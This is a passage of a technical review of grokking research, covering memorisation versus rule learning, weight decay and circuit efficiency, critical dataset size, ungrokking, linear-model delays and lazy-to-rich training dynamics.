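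If memorising helps a network learn a rule, training first on random labels should help too. The researchers trained networks on a small set of randomly labelled examples, then switched to a large set with the true labels. The networks learned the rule faster than if they had started with the large set, and the second layer grew as quickly as it did with true labels. Training first on random labels also helped a Transformer learn modular addition.

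This is the best evidence here that fitting random labels can help a network learn a rule, an effect that a simple race between memorising and rule learning leaves out. But the stored answers themselves don't seem to help. The proof relies only on the early growth of the second layer, which can happen before the network has memorised much. On the six-digit task, choosing better starting sizes for the layers' weights eliminated the small dataset's advantage. A network with well-chosen starting weights may therefore gain little from memorising first.

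### Two ways to measure memorising

Measuring T_mem in a separate random-label run excludes rule learning, but part of the measured time still goes on preparation that also helps with other tasks. To measure how much, Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, trained an image classifier on one set of random labels, stopped it at various points, and gave it a new set of random labels for the same pictures. After about five epochs, each further epoch on the first set saved roughly one epoch on the second.

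If the network had spent its time only on storing individual labels, training on the first set should not have helped, because none of those labels were useful for the second. The saving was similar when the second set used different pictures. Training first on pictures made of random pixels also helped, and for a range of training lengths, each epoch on them saved more than one epoch on the second set. The alignment with the pictures' main directions of variation that Maennel and colleagues found can't be the whole explanation, because the random pixels had no such directions in common with the real pictures.

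Part of the benefit came from larger weights. The last layer's weights grew about 24-fold in 45 epochs, and when Yu and Guth shrank them back to their original size, that layer's contribution disappeared. The earlier layers still helped after the same shrinking, so they had learned something useful about processing images. These experiments used one network design and one image dataset, but they suggest that T_mem can include a good deal of learning that is useful beyond memorisation.

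This doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison with T_gen. If both runs include the same preparation time, subtracting it from both changes the ratio of their times but not which is shorter. However, a task with a rule might prepare the network faster than random labels do, in which case the preparation times would differ.

The random suffix avoids this problem because the network memorises and learns the rule with the same weights at the same time, but it also changes the task. Normally, nothing is left to memorise once the rule fits every training example. With a suffix, the network has to keep memorising, which could take up weights or alter the features that it would otherwise use for the rule. The suffix measures memorising alongside rule learning, and T_mem measures it without a rule, so neither gives the time that memorising would take in the original run.

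Another within-run method is to give some training examples wrong answers, as Power and colleagues did. Unlike the suffix, the wrong answers conflict with the rule. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) did this with 35% of the training answers in addition modulo 97. A network with one hidden layer learned both the rule and the wrong answers. Some of its neurons had weights shaped like the waves used by the rule. Removing the least wave-like neurons made the network lose the wrong answers but keep the rule. Removing the most wave-like ones had the opposite effect.

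Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found much less separation in Transformers with four or eight layers. They gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. On four-digit addition, the network first learned to give the correct answers to nearly all of these examples, although it had never been shown those answers, and only later memorised the wrong ones. It still computed the correct answers after that. Partway through the network, its internal values gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. By the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one almost every time.

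They also tested whether memorising depended on the rule. In a second task, the network had to combine two facts, for example that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Recalling a memorised wrong answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" doesn't require knowing about Drew. Yet when the researchers removed the traces of intermediate names like Drew from the network's internal values, it became much worse at recalling its memorised answers. Its accuracy on new questions fell even more.

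Depth may explain why the two studies disagree. A network with one hidden layer has no later layer to correct the rule's result, so its neurons have to apply the rule and memorise exceptions in parallel. A deeper network can apply the rule first and then correct the result for exceptions. If so, memorising exceptions in a deep network may depend on how much of the rule it has already learned, which a separate run on random labels can't measure.

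Measures of memorisation can also disagree because they define it differently. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares a network's accuracy on random labels with an older score, which is based on how much better a network does on an example when that example is in its training set. The two were not correlated on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in a hundred categories. The older score depends on whether the other examples teach the network the right answer, so it partly measures generalisation. Random labels avoid this because a network can't learn them from other examples.

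### In parallel or one after the other?

*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a 2023 discussion between Kaarel and Dmitry on the online forum LessWrong, predates most of these experiments and considers two ways the solutions might form. One is that training wanders until it happens upon a tiny version of a good mechanism, then strengthens it. The other is that both mechanisms grow from the start of training at different speeds. Kaarel found it easier to see why memorising would be fast on the first view, and asked whether the two views might be the same.

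Dmitry suggested that storing one example takes roughly one adjustable weight, so a network can find many of these small improvements at once. A rule needs many weights to work together and is of little use until it is partly built, but then it improves faster and faster. The real puzzle for Dmitry was why networks sometimes generalise so long after memorising, since in an ordinary race between memorising and rule learning, both might develop together. In most of the networks that Dmitry and Nina Rimsky had trained on modular addition, held-out performance improved rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50%.

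A commenter proposed a "handwavy" version of the parallel view, in which the network memorises most of its examples while learning an inaccurate version of the rule in a separate part of its weight space. The rule later takes over, on this view, because it is more stable or performs better. Another commenter thought that memorising would hinder learning the rule, because the examples already memorised would no longer push the network towards it.

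Later experiments bear on these informal opinions. The suffix results and the run that Song and Ye traced both fit the parallel view, since the rule was developing while the networks were still memorising. Neither rules out a brief search beforehand, because nobody can detect a mechanism until it reaches a certain size. The idea of separate parts fits the neurons that Doshi and colleagues could remove independently, but not the deeper networks of Du and colleagues, in which memorised answers relied on the rule's intermediate results.

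## Why the first solution found may not last: weight decay

It is not obvious why further training should replace a network's memorised answers with a rule that gives the same ones. The LessWrong commenter suggested that the rule is more stable or performs better, but didn't say in what respect. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that weight decay gradually shifts strength from the stored answers to the rule, because the rule can produce equally confident predictions from smaller weights. On this account, the network memorises first because that is faster, but ends up with the rule because it is more efficient.

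Davies and colleagues had simply assumed that training ultimately prefers the rule. The efficiency account puts a measurable quantity in place of that assumption.

### Confident answers from small weights

A network gives every possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For addition modulo 113, if the right answer's score is 5 higher than each of the others, its probability is 57%. With a lead of 10, it is 99.5%. The network picks the right answer either way, but a larger lead means a lower loss. So even after training accuracy reaches 100%, gradient descent keeps widening this lead, usually by enlarging the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and they settle where the two effects balance.

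Varma and colleagues call a solution efficient if it produces large scores from weights with a small norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose the stored answers need twice as large a norm as the rule to produce the same scores. Shifting part of each score from the stored answers to the rule leaves every training prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty on the weights. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss even after the network gets every training example right.

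### A simulation with both solutions built in

To check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, they built a simulation in which both solutions exist from the start. Training adjusts only their strengths, w_G for the rule and w_M for the stored answers. On a training example, both solutions support the right answer, which scores w_G + w_M. On a new example, the rule supports the right answer, which scores w_G, but the stored answers support a wrong one, which scores w_M. The simulated network therefore gets new examples right only if w_G is larger than w_M.

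Each strength is the product of two numbers, and gradient descent adjusts all four:

$$w_G = g_1 g_2, \qquad w_M = m_1 m_2$$

The researchers can use the products to set the speeds, because g₁ grows at a rate proportional to g₂, and vice versa. Both g₁ and m₁ start at zero. If m₂ starts at 1 and g₂ at 0.005, g₁ initially grows 200 times more slowly than m₁.

The efficiencies enter through the penalty on the weights:

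$$\alpha\left[\bigl(w_G^{1/\kappa} P_G\bigr)^2 + \bigl(w_M^{1/\kappa} P_M\bigr)^2\right]$$

P_G and P_M are the norms that the two solutions need at strength 1, so a smaller P means a more efficient solution. The number κ describes how quickly the scores grow when all the weights grow together, and α is the strength of weight decay. With κ = 1.2, α = 0.005 and m₂ starting at 1, the three cases were:

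| Case | g₂ at the start | P_G | P_M | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule slower but more efficient | 0.005 | 1 | 2 | stays high, then falls (grokking) |
| Rule slower and less efficient | 0.005 | 4 | 2 | stays high |
| Equal speeds, rule more efficient | 1 | 1 | 2 | falls along with training loss |

In the grokking case, the rule became noticeable only at about step 2,500. It then replaced the stored answers, and the total norm fell.

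Varma and colleagues also proved that if κ is below 2, each solution's final strength is proportional to P raised to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). For κ = 1.2, that power is −3, so if the rule has a norm of 1 and the stored answers have a norm of 2, the rule ends up eight times as strong, whichever grew first. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient solution ends up with all the strength.

The simulation also contains suppression, because the two solutions share one loss. But weight decay stops the scores from rising indefinitely, so when memorising levels off, the network still gives wrong answers roughly a tenth of the probability on training examples, as calculated from the settings above. The rule grows by reducing this leftover error. In the terms of Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the clock slows down but never stops. Weight decay therefore favours the efficient solution and also preserves some of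 the error that the rule needs in order to grow.

Since the researchers chose both speeds, the simulation can't explain why real networks learn rules slowly. They list that as an open question.

### The critical dataset size

Whether the rule is the more efficient solution depends on the size of the dataset. A network can store five examples with very small weights, but each additional example requires larger ones. A rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. The two solutions are equally efficient at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. A network should end up with the rule if it has more data than that, and with stored answers if it has less. As long as there is some weight decay, its strength should not affect the critical size, because the same penalty applies to both solutions.

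They tested the premise on one-layer Transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They used networks trained on random labels to measure how large the weights must be to memorise, a new use for a control that had measured training time. To measure the same for the rule, they used networks trained on large datasets, after checking that the waves of the modular-addition method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when they had more examples to store, while the rule networks needed the same norm whatever the size of the dataset.

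Efficiency varied a great deal between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks outperformed some of the rule networks on this measure. The critical size therefore depends on the run as well as the task.

### Losing the rule

The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already found, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table of 12,769 entries, then continued training on a small part of it, between 390 and 1,494 entries in one set of runs. The networks already answered all of these entries correctly. On the smallest sets, accuracy on the rest of the table still fell almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

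Final accuracy changed sharply with the size of the reduced dataset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicted. Networks also lost the rule on many of the nine other tasks tested, and on most of the tasks the transition again came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that a network keeps the first solution it finds. Ordinary grokking already contradicts that claim, but it is consistent with a weaker one, that a network can move from stored answers to a rule but never back. In these runs the network starts with the rule and has yet to develop the stored answers. If the outcome depended only on which solution was available first, the network would keep the rule. Yet the rule can disappear, and whether it does depends on how many training examples are left.

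The researchers only removed examples, so new training material can't explain the forgetting, although it often makes networks forget an old task. Difficulty finding good features can't explain it either, since the network already had them.

Varma and colleagues suggested that efficiency also explains why in-context learning fades, although in Nguyen and Reddy's full Transformer, extra weight decay on the attention head made copying fade.

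### Generalisation that stops partway

Near the critical dataset size, neither solution has much of an advantage. Depending on κ, the theory allows either one solution to remain or a mixture of both to persist, and a mixture should give intermediate accuracy on new examples. To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained networks with ten random seeds at each of twenty dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs ended with partial generalisation. In their main example, held-out accuracy settled at 83%.

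These runs may not have finished changing. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% accuracy at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the rule has several versions and that the more efficient ones take longer to find. They expect many of the partially generalising runs would have reached full accuracy with more training.

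A network's starting point also mattered, which it wouldn't if efficiency alone determined the outcome, as the simple theory assumes. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% held-out accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the rule kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. At small dataset sizes, networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not found the best solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept. The first solution a network finds doesn't fix the outcome, but it can influence it for millions of epochs.

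### Four patterns by size and data

Yufei Huang and colleagues, in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 113, with eleven seeds per setting. Wider networks needed fewer examples to learn the rule: about 3,000 at width 64, compared with 4,000 at width 32. Wider networks could also memorise more. Plotted against network size, the critical dataset size therefore falls while the memorising capacity rises, and the two lines divide the graph into regions:

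| Amount of training data | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than it can memorise | memorises part of the data, then learns some or all of the rule | width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Below capacity, above the critical size | memorises everything, then learns the rule | width 64, 3,000 examples |
| Near the critical size | memorises everything, then generalises partially | width 32, 3,000 examples |
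| Below capacity and the critical size | memorises everything and doesn't generalise | width 32, 2,600 examples |

In the first two rows, the norm of the weights rose as the overfull networks learned the rule and fell as the larger ones grokked. This supports the idea that they learn the rule for different reasons. An overfull network still makes mistakes on its training set, and learning the rule reduces them, even though its weights grow. A network that has already memorised its training set can learn the rule because doing so allows its weights to shrink.

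The map also gives an explanation of double descent over model size. With 2,600 examples, held-out accuracy rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, then partly recovered. The smallest networks couldn't memorise the data, while the medium ones memorised it without generalising. The largest had a critical size close enough to 2,600 to generalise partially, but none grokked fully with so few examples. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip by raising the critical size. When they tested this with (a + b)² modulo 113 and 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened for plain addition with the same amount of data.

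In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with at least as many subtraction examples that had random labels. A network then had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised well on addition. Using 6,000 random examples instead of 3,000 made little difference. This is far more interference than So and colleagues saw from their four random bits. Huang and colleagues argue that a network that must keep memorising has no opportunity to replace its stored answers, so it learns the rule only when it has plenty of spare capacity.

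Final accuracy is an imperfect basis for estimating the critical size, because a network that hasn't generalised by the end of a run may still do so later. With few examples, finding the rule can take millions of epochs. Wider networks also tend to find the rule sooner, up to a point, so some of the apparent fall in the critical size with width may be a difference in speed.

The boundary between the first two rows is also disputable. On this map it depends only on capacity, but Song and Ye's networks still generalised without delay at sizes well above that needed to store their training set. Speed seems to matter at this boundary, even if efficiency determines what happens later.

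### Same rule, different weights

If weight decay always brought a network to the most efficient version of a rule, how the network learned the rule would not affect its final solution. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, using the same data, design and weight decay. They controlled how the networks learned by multiplying the starting weights by a constant, since larger starting weights produce grokking. They counted a run as grokking if the generalisation delay was longer than the time taken to fit the training set.

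On addition modulo 113, both kinds of network learned to use waves, and each neuron mostly handled one frequency. On a second task, the networks had to classify a 16 × 16 grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, as ordered or disordered. Both kinds did this by measuring the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions.

The differences appeared when the researchers set the smallest weights to zero and measured how fast accuracy fell. Among the steadily trained addition networks, those with smaller starting weights could lose more weights without harm. Among the grokked networks, the size of the starting weights made no such difference. When a network had small starting weights and was trained with ten times the usual weight decay, deleting 95% of its weights reduced accuracy by 5%.

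That last network was close to failing, because its waves were breaking down and a further 30% of weight decay prevented learning altogether. The advantage of steady training also disappeared when the batch size went from 64 to 200, and it never appeared on the magnet task. Steady training is not a general recipe for compact networks, then, but two networks can compute the same rule with very different economy. (Deleting weights is also not the same test as comparing norms, so these results don't directly measure efficiency in the sense of Varma and colleagues.)

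*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) compares a network that grokked with one that memorised, on a task that requires tracking nested brackets. In the memorising network, the internal values for different nesting depths were 150 times further apart, and a linear formula recovered the depth from them more accurately (R² of 0.95, against 0.71 in the grokked network). The grokked network's more compressed code fits the efficiency account, although weight decay penalises weights rather than internal values.

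### Proved bounds on the delay

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that weight decay controls the delay between memorising and generalising in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is always zero, and the only training example is (1, 0). Training quickly brings w₁ to zero, so the model fits its data. But the example doesn't involve w₂, so w₂ stays close to its random starting value and the model is wrong about (0, 1). Only weight decay shrinks w₂, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With ηλ = 0.0001, halving w₂ takes about 6,900 steps.

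A model with many more coefficients than examples has many directions like w₂. For n examples with m random features each, Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

$$t_{\text{fit}} \le \frac{n\,\ln(14\,m\nu^2/\varepsilon)}{2\,\eta\, s}, \qquad t_{\text{gen}} \ge \frac{\ln\bigl((m-n)\,\nu^2/(8m\varepsilon)\bigr)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}$$

Here t_fit is the time by which the training error stays below ε, and t_gen is the time at which the error on new data first falls below ε. The starting coefficients have variance ν², and s depends on the training inputs. Weight decay appears only in the bound on t_gen. Their default settings were n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, ν² = 1 and ε = 0.01, for which s is about 0.47. The bounds then give:

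| λ | Fits the training data within | Accurate on new data no sooner than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,500 steps | 1,200 steps |
| 0.0001 | 1,500 steps | 12,000 steps |
| 0.00001 | 1,500 steps | 120,000 steps |

With weight decay at λ = 0.001, the bounds don't guarantee any delay between fitting and generalising. Each tenfold reduction below that multiplies the lower bound on the time to generalise by ten, without affecting the bound on the time to fit. In simulations, the measured times changed with the settings much as the bounds predict. Two-layer networks with all weights trained behaved similarly, though Xu and colleagues tested them on a simple target, which was to always output zero.

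This dependence on weight decay is steeper than the one measured for T_gen in modular-arithmetic networks. The linear model also has no memorised answers for a rule to replace. Its errors on new data come from the part of its random starting weights that the training data do not affect. The model shows clearly how weight decay can determine the length of a delay, but it supports the efficiency account only in a general way, because nothing in it corresponds to learning a rule slowly.

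### Grokking without weight decay

In the linear model, removing weight decay makes the delay infinite. Real networks can grok without it, as in the best-known grokking run, on division modulo 97. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient solutions, which adds to the effect of weight decay. They did not test this suggestion, which would explain why networks still grok without weight decay but take longer.

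*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular-arithmetic networks that generalised without weight decay while their weight norm kept increasing. This refutes the idea that the weights must shrink before a network can generalise. It is less of a problem for the efficiency explanation, which concerns how large the scores are relative to the weights. Without weight decay nothing limits the scores, so the norm can grow even as the network shifts towards the more efficient solution.

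Weight decay makes a large difference to how often networks grok. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes networks with about 12,000 parameters, trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of runs grokked, compared with 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1. With about ten runs per setting, the difference between 20% and 27% could be chance, but the jump to 90% is too big to be explained that way.

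Some failures without weight decay are caused by rounding. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes runs in which held-out accuracy started to rise and then abruptly stopped. As a network grows more confident, the probabilities of the wrong answers become so small that the computer rounds them away. In 32-bit arithmetic this can happen once the right answer's score leads by about 17. The calculated loss on that example is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient. Learning stalls when this happens across a large share of the training set. Because rounding caused the stall, the network's final state is not evidence that gradient descent prefers stored answers. Weight decay helps here by keeping the scores small.

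The solvable model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* can grok without weight decay, but the amount of regularisation still determines whether it can reach a given accuracy on new data. So far, measurements of T_mem and T_gen provide little evidence about training without weight decay. Song and Ye tried six primes without weight decay and could locate both the crossing point and the onset for only two.

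Networks that find a rule without weight decay may also lose it. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network without weight decay on a small set of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. Held-out accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They saw a similar late collapse in a Transformer that had learned modular addition. Varma and colleagues caused networks to lose the rule by removing training examples, but here the training data never changed.

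The collapsed networks were in a different state from their earlier memorising one. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), by the same researchers, shuffles the entries of each weight matrix and compares the result with what theory predicts for random numbers. In the digit network, the shuffled matrices matched the prediction before generalisation and at its peak, and strong outliers appeared only when held-out accuracy began to fall. Weight decay of 0.01 reduced both the outliers and the fall in accuracy, as one would expect if decay protects the rule, but eliminated neither. The remaining fall in accuracy is hard to explain by efficiency, because the dataset was large enough for the network to find the rule and had not shrunk since.

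## Explanations that do not rest on a race

The speed-race account and the efficiency account both assume two separate solutions. But a delay before generalising can appear in a model with only one solution to find, and networks drawn at random can generalise without training. So neither a delay nor good accuracy on new examples proves there was a race.

### One improvement, measured two ways

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) produced a delay between memorisation and generalisation in about the simplest model possible. A "teacher" multiplies each number in the input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form starts with random coefficients and learns the teacher's from examples by gradient descent. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

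The student's error can point in many directions, and the training examples don't cover them all equally. Let ν be how much the training inputs vary in a given direction. Without weight decay, the two losses at time t are approximately these averages over all directions, where η is the learning rate:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \text{average of } \nu e^{-4\eta\nu t}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \text{average of } e^{-4\eta\nu t}$$

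Where ν is small, an error barely raises the training loss, so gradient descent is slow to correct it. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the same error counts in full on them. How uneven the training inputs are depends on r, the number of coefficients divided by the number of training examples. If r is below 1, both losses eventually shrink at the same rate, but the loss on new examples stays larger by a constant factor:

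$$L_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{L_{\text{train}}}{(1-\sqrt{r})^2}$$

Take 810 coefficients and 1,000 examples, so that r = 0.81 and the factor is 100. With η = 0.01, each loss falls tenfold about every 5,800 steps (leaving out a factor in the exact formula that changes more slowly). Suppose that ε = 0.0004, so an answer must be within 0.02 of the truth, and start counting late in training, when the training loss is 0.001:

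| Steps | Training loss | Training accuracy | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 47% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 5,800 | 0.0001 | 95% | 0.01 | 16% |
| 11,500 | 0.00001 | 100% | 0.001 | 47% |
| 17,300 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.0001 | 95% |

Held-out accuracy reaches 95% about 11,500 steps after training accuracy does. The held-out loss falls at the same steady rate throughout, including when it crosses the threshold, and the delay is the time it takes to fall by a factor of 100. A plot of the accuracies alone would make it look as though the model first memorised and then understood.

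This is a counterexample to the claim about order, at least as a general law. A model with 810 coefficients can't fit 1,000 random labels, so its T_mem is infinite. T_gen is finite and therefore shorter, so under the speed-race account there should be no delay.

The theory also predicts how long the delay should be:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\sqrt{r})}{2\eta(1-\sqrt{r})^2}$$

With four times as many examples, r falls to about 0.2 and the delay to about 100 steps. Levi and colleagues found that their formulas matched simulations without any fitted numbers. If there are more coefficients than examples, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, and the held-out loss stops falling at 1 − 1/r. Only weight decay can reduce it further, as in the ridge regression that Xu and colleagues analysed.

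Levi and colleagues say that this is not a general theory of grokking. Held-out loss in real networks sometimes rises before it falls, and networks that have learned modular addition have weights with a special structure. The linear model shows neither feature. Power and colleagues saw held-out loss rise and then fall in their runs, so a smooth decline measured against a threshold can't fully explain those runs. A defender of the speed-race account can therefore accept the linear result and still hold that something different happens in modular arithmetic.

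A single process of improvement is harder to rule out for the very short delays near Song and Ye's onset, which may reflect only a small advantage on training examples. Checking whether the held-out loss ever rose in those runs would help to test this explanation.

### Fixed features first, better features later

Another explanation keeps the idea of two stages but describes them as two ways of learning. For small changes in the weights w, a network's output f for an input x is nearly linear in the change:

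$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, and the gradient ∇f measures how the output changes with each weight. While the approximation holds, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at the start, and training only adjusts how much of each feature to use. Researchers call this lazy training. Once the weights have moved far enough, the features change too, and researchers call the training rich.

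Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that a grokking network first fits its training set using its initial features. These don't suit the task, so the network does badly on new examples until it later learns features that suit the task better.

They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With α = 100, the weights need to move only a hundredth as far to change the output by the same amount, so the network can fit its data before its features have changed much. Increasing α lengthened the delay and reducing it could remove the delay, both in a two-layer network on modular arithmetic and in the one-layer Transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The two-layer network also grokked without weight decay while the size of its weights increased.

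On this account, grokking requires starting features that suit the task badly, a network that starts out lazy, and an intermediate amount of data. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the data requirement with a task in which the answer is half the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. The number of examples needed to generalise grows as D² with fixed features, but only as D if the network learns features. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100 when D = 100. With 1,000 examples, a lazy network can fit the training set but can't generalise until its features change. With far more than 10,000, it would generalise from the start.

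*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the two stages mathematically. Training first converges quickly to the fixed-feature solution, then drifts slowly towards the solution a rich network would find. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the second stage.

### Why fixed features fail on modular addition

The weak point of any account of this kind is the claim that the starting features don't suit the task. The explanation would be circular if the only evidence for this claim were that the network failed to generalise at first. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved the claim for modular addition in *Why Do You Grok?*. They built on a 2023 proof by Lyu and others that grokking can occur when gradient descent acts like a fixed-feature method early on and later develops a different preference, such as one for small weights.

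The proof relies on the numbers being arbitrary symbols to the network. If the row headings, column headings and answers of an addition table are each scrambled separately, a network with random starting weights cannot distinguish the scrambled table from the original, so on average it must learn both equally well. A fixed-feature method would therefore need features that suit every scrambled table at once. This is impossible because, with n training examples, its output is always a combination of n functions built from features fixed before it saw any data, and there are far too many scrambled tables for those functions to fit.

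A network that learns features faces the same scrambling, but it can choose its features after seeing the answers.

Mohamadi and colleagues state the result for a version of the task in which the network receives a, b and c and reports whether a + b = c. A fixed-feature method must train on at least a constant fraction of the p³ possible triples, or its average loss will be at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. By contrast, they proved that a network that fits its training data with small enough weights needs to train on a share of the triples that shrinks roughly as 1/p. In the usual version, where the network outputs the answer, the share of examples needed shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3), so it halves when the prime is eight times as large. Experiments with primes from 113 to 613 supported this.

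The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant fraction, which matters because the standard experiments train on half the table. A more general version covers any fixed fraction short of the whole table and shows that the loss stays of the same order as that of a model that always outputs zero. This result about loss doesn't determine exactly how many answers would be wrong.

They also proved that a wide enough network can fit its training set using fixed features alone. Together, these results explain why memorising comes first on this task. A wide enough lazy network can store the answers, but no network, whatever its design, can learn the rule until its features change. This is a stronger claim than that memorising is faster.

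In the experiments, the features barely changed before the network had fitted its training set and changed drastically afterwards. Smaller starting weights reduced the delay and could eliminate it.

### What this means for the effect of width

Kumar and colleagues point out that widening a network also makes it lazier, if researchers set the starting weights and learning rates in the usual way. Song and Ye attributed the delays in wide networks in the modular division experiments to the rapid fall in T_mem, but the delays may instead occur because wide networks can fit the data without changing their features. Both effects grow with width, so varying the width can't separate them.

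Changing the output scale could test the speed-race account, because it leaves capacity unchanged. The account would pass a difficult test if the delay always appeared exactly when T_mem dropped below T_gen, and would fail if a larger scale could create a delay without changing the order of the two times. Song and Ye tested different starting weights, which have a similar effect, but had too few usable cases to decide.

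The lazy-to-rich theory is arguably compatible with the race account, because it explains where the two speeds come from. On this reading, a network memorises using fixed features, and T_gen is mostly the time it takes to learn new ones. Kumar and colleagues themselves say their argument agrees with Davies and colleagues' view that a network learns different patterns at different speeds. Jeong and colleagues' finding that grokking networks spent almost all their time searching for features also fits both accounts.

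The reply is largely right, but the theory also lets one calculate, before training begins, how well the starting features match the right answers, which two measured times don't show. A lazy network whose features match well should generalise at once, even if memorising would also have been quick. The delay therefore comes from a bad match combined with a lazy start, and isn't inherent in the task. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple layered linear models, goes further and describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation. Scaling down the starting weights or the output, or scaling up the targets, removes the delay.

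Large starting weights make a network lazy, so the theory could also explain why weight size and grokking are so often correlated. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation as widely observed but the causal relationship as unresolved.

### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found that features start to change before held-out accuracy begins to rise, which makes the lazy-to-rich account harder to confirm. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a readout (the last layer), which turns that representation into a score for each answer.

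To measure the quality of the representation separately from the network's answers, the researchers projected it onto random directions and counted how many were needed before a linear rule could usually separate the labels. A better representation needs fewer directions. On modular addition, combining rearrangements and a parity task, this number fell gradually throughout training. On held-out examples, between 5% and 50% of the total drop came before held-out accuracy began to rise. On training examples, the share was between 20% and 80%, but that figure is harder to interpret because a network can also separate its training examples by memorising them.

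Meanwhile, the readout was adapting to the training set. Chou and colleagues compared how well the right labels could be learned from the representation for training examples and for held-out ones. The advantage for training examples peaked around the time the network had fitted them, then faded as the network generalised. The advantage was much smaller in matching runs without grokking.

This seems to conflict with Mohamadi and colleagues, who saw almost no change in the features before their networks had fitted the training set. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the figures from Chou and colleagues cover everything up to the rise in held-out accuracy, including the long stretch after the networks have fitted the training set. The two studies also used different measures and networks. Still, a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which networks learn no useful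 features until generalisation begins, is wrong for these tasks. Nanda and colleagues had already seen the waves used for modular addition develop well before the held-out loss fell.

This explanation also involves two speeds, but they are those of the encoder and the readout, which work together in every solution, so one solution never overtakes another. It therefore suggests a different change to training. If the readout learns faster than the encoder, slowing the readout should shorten the delay, however long the network takes to fit random labels. In the toy experiments of Liu and colleagues, the relative speed of the readout did affect the outcome. But slowing the readout also slows memorising, so the speed-race account could also explain this result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure T_mem again after each change.

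Chou and colleagues also used their measures to question a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits. The original researchers had produced it by multiplying the starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of 60,000 pictures. In this run, the representation got worse before held-out accuracy rose, and a newly fitted readout did better than the network's own. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay and the warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues call the original case spurious grokking. The label is a little harsh, since held-out accuracy did rise late, but the example is a good reason not to treat every delayed rise as the discovery of a rule.

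### Are good solutions simply more common?

The remaining explanation, known as the volume hypothesis, is that most of the weight settings that fit a training set also generalise. If so, any reasonable method of fitting the data would probably find one that generalises, so the explanation does not depend on how training proceeds. "Volume" refers to how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution takes up.

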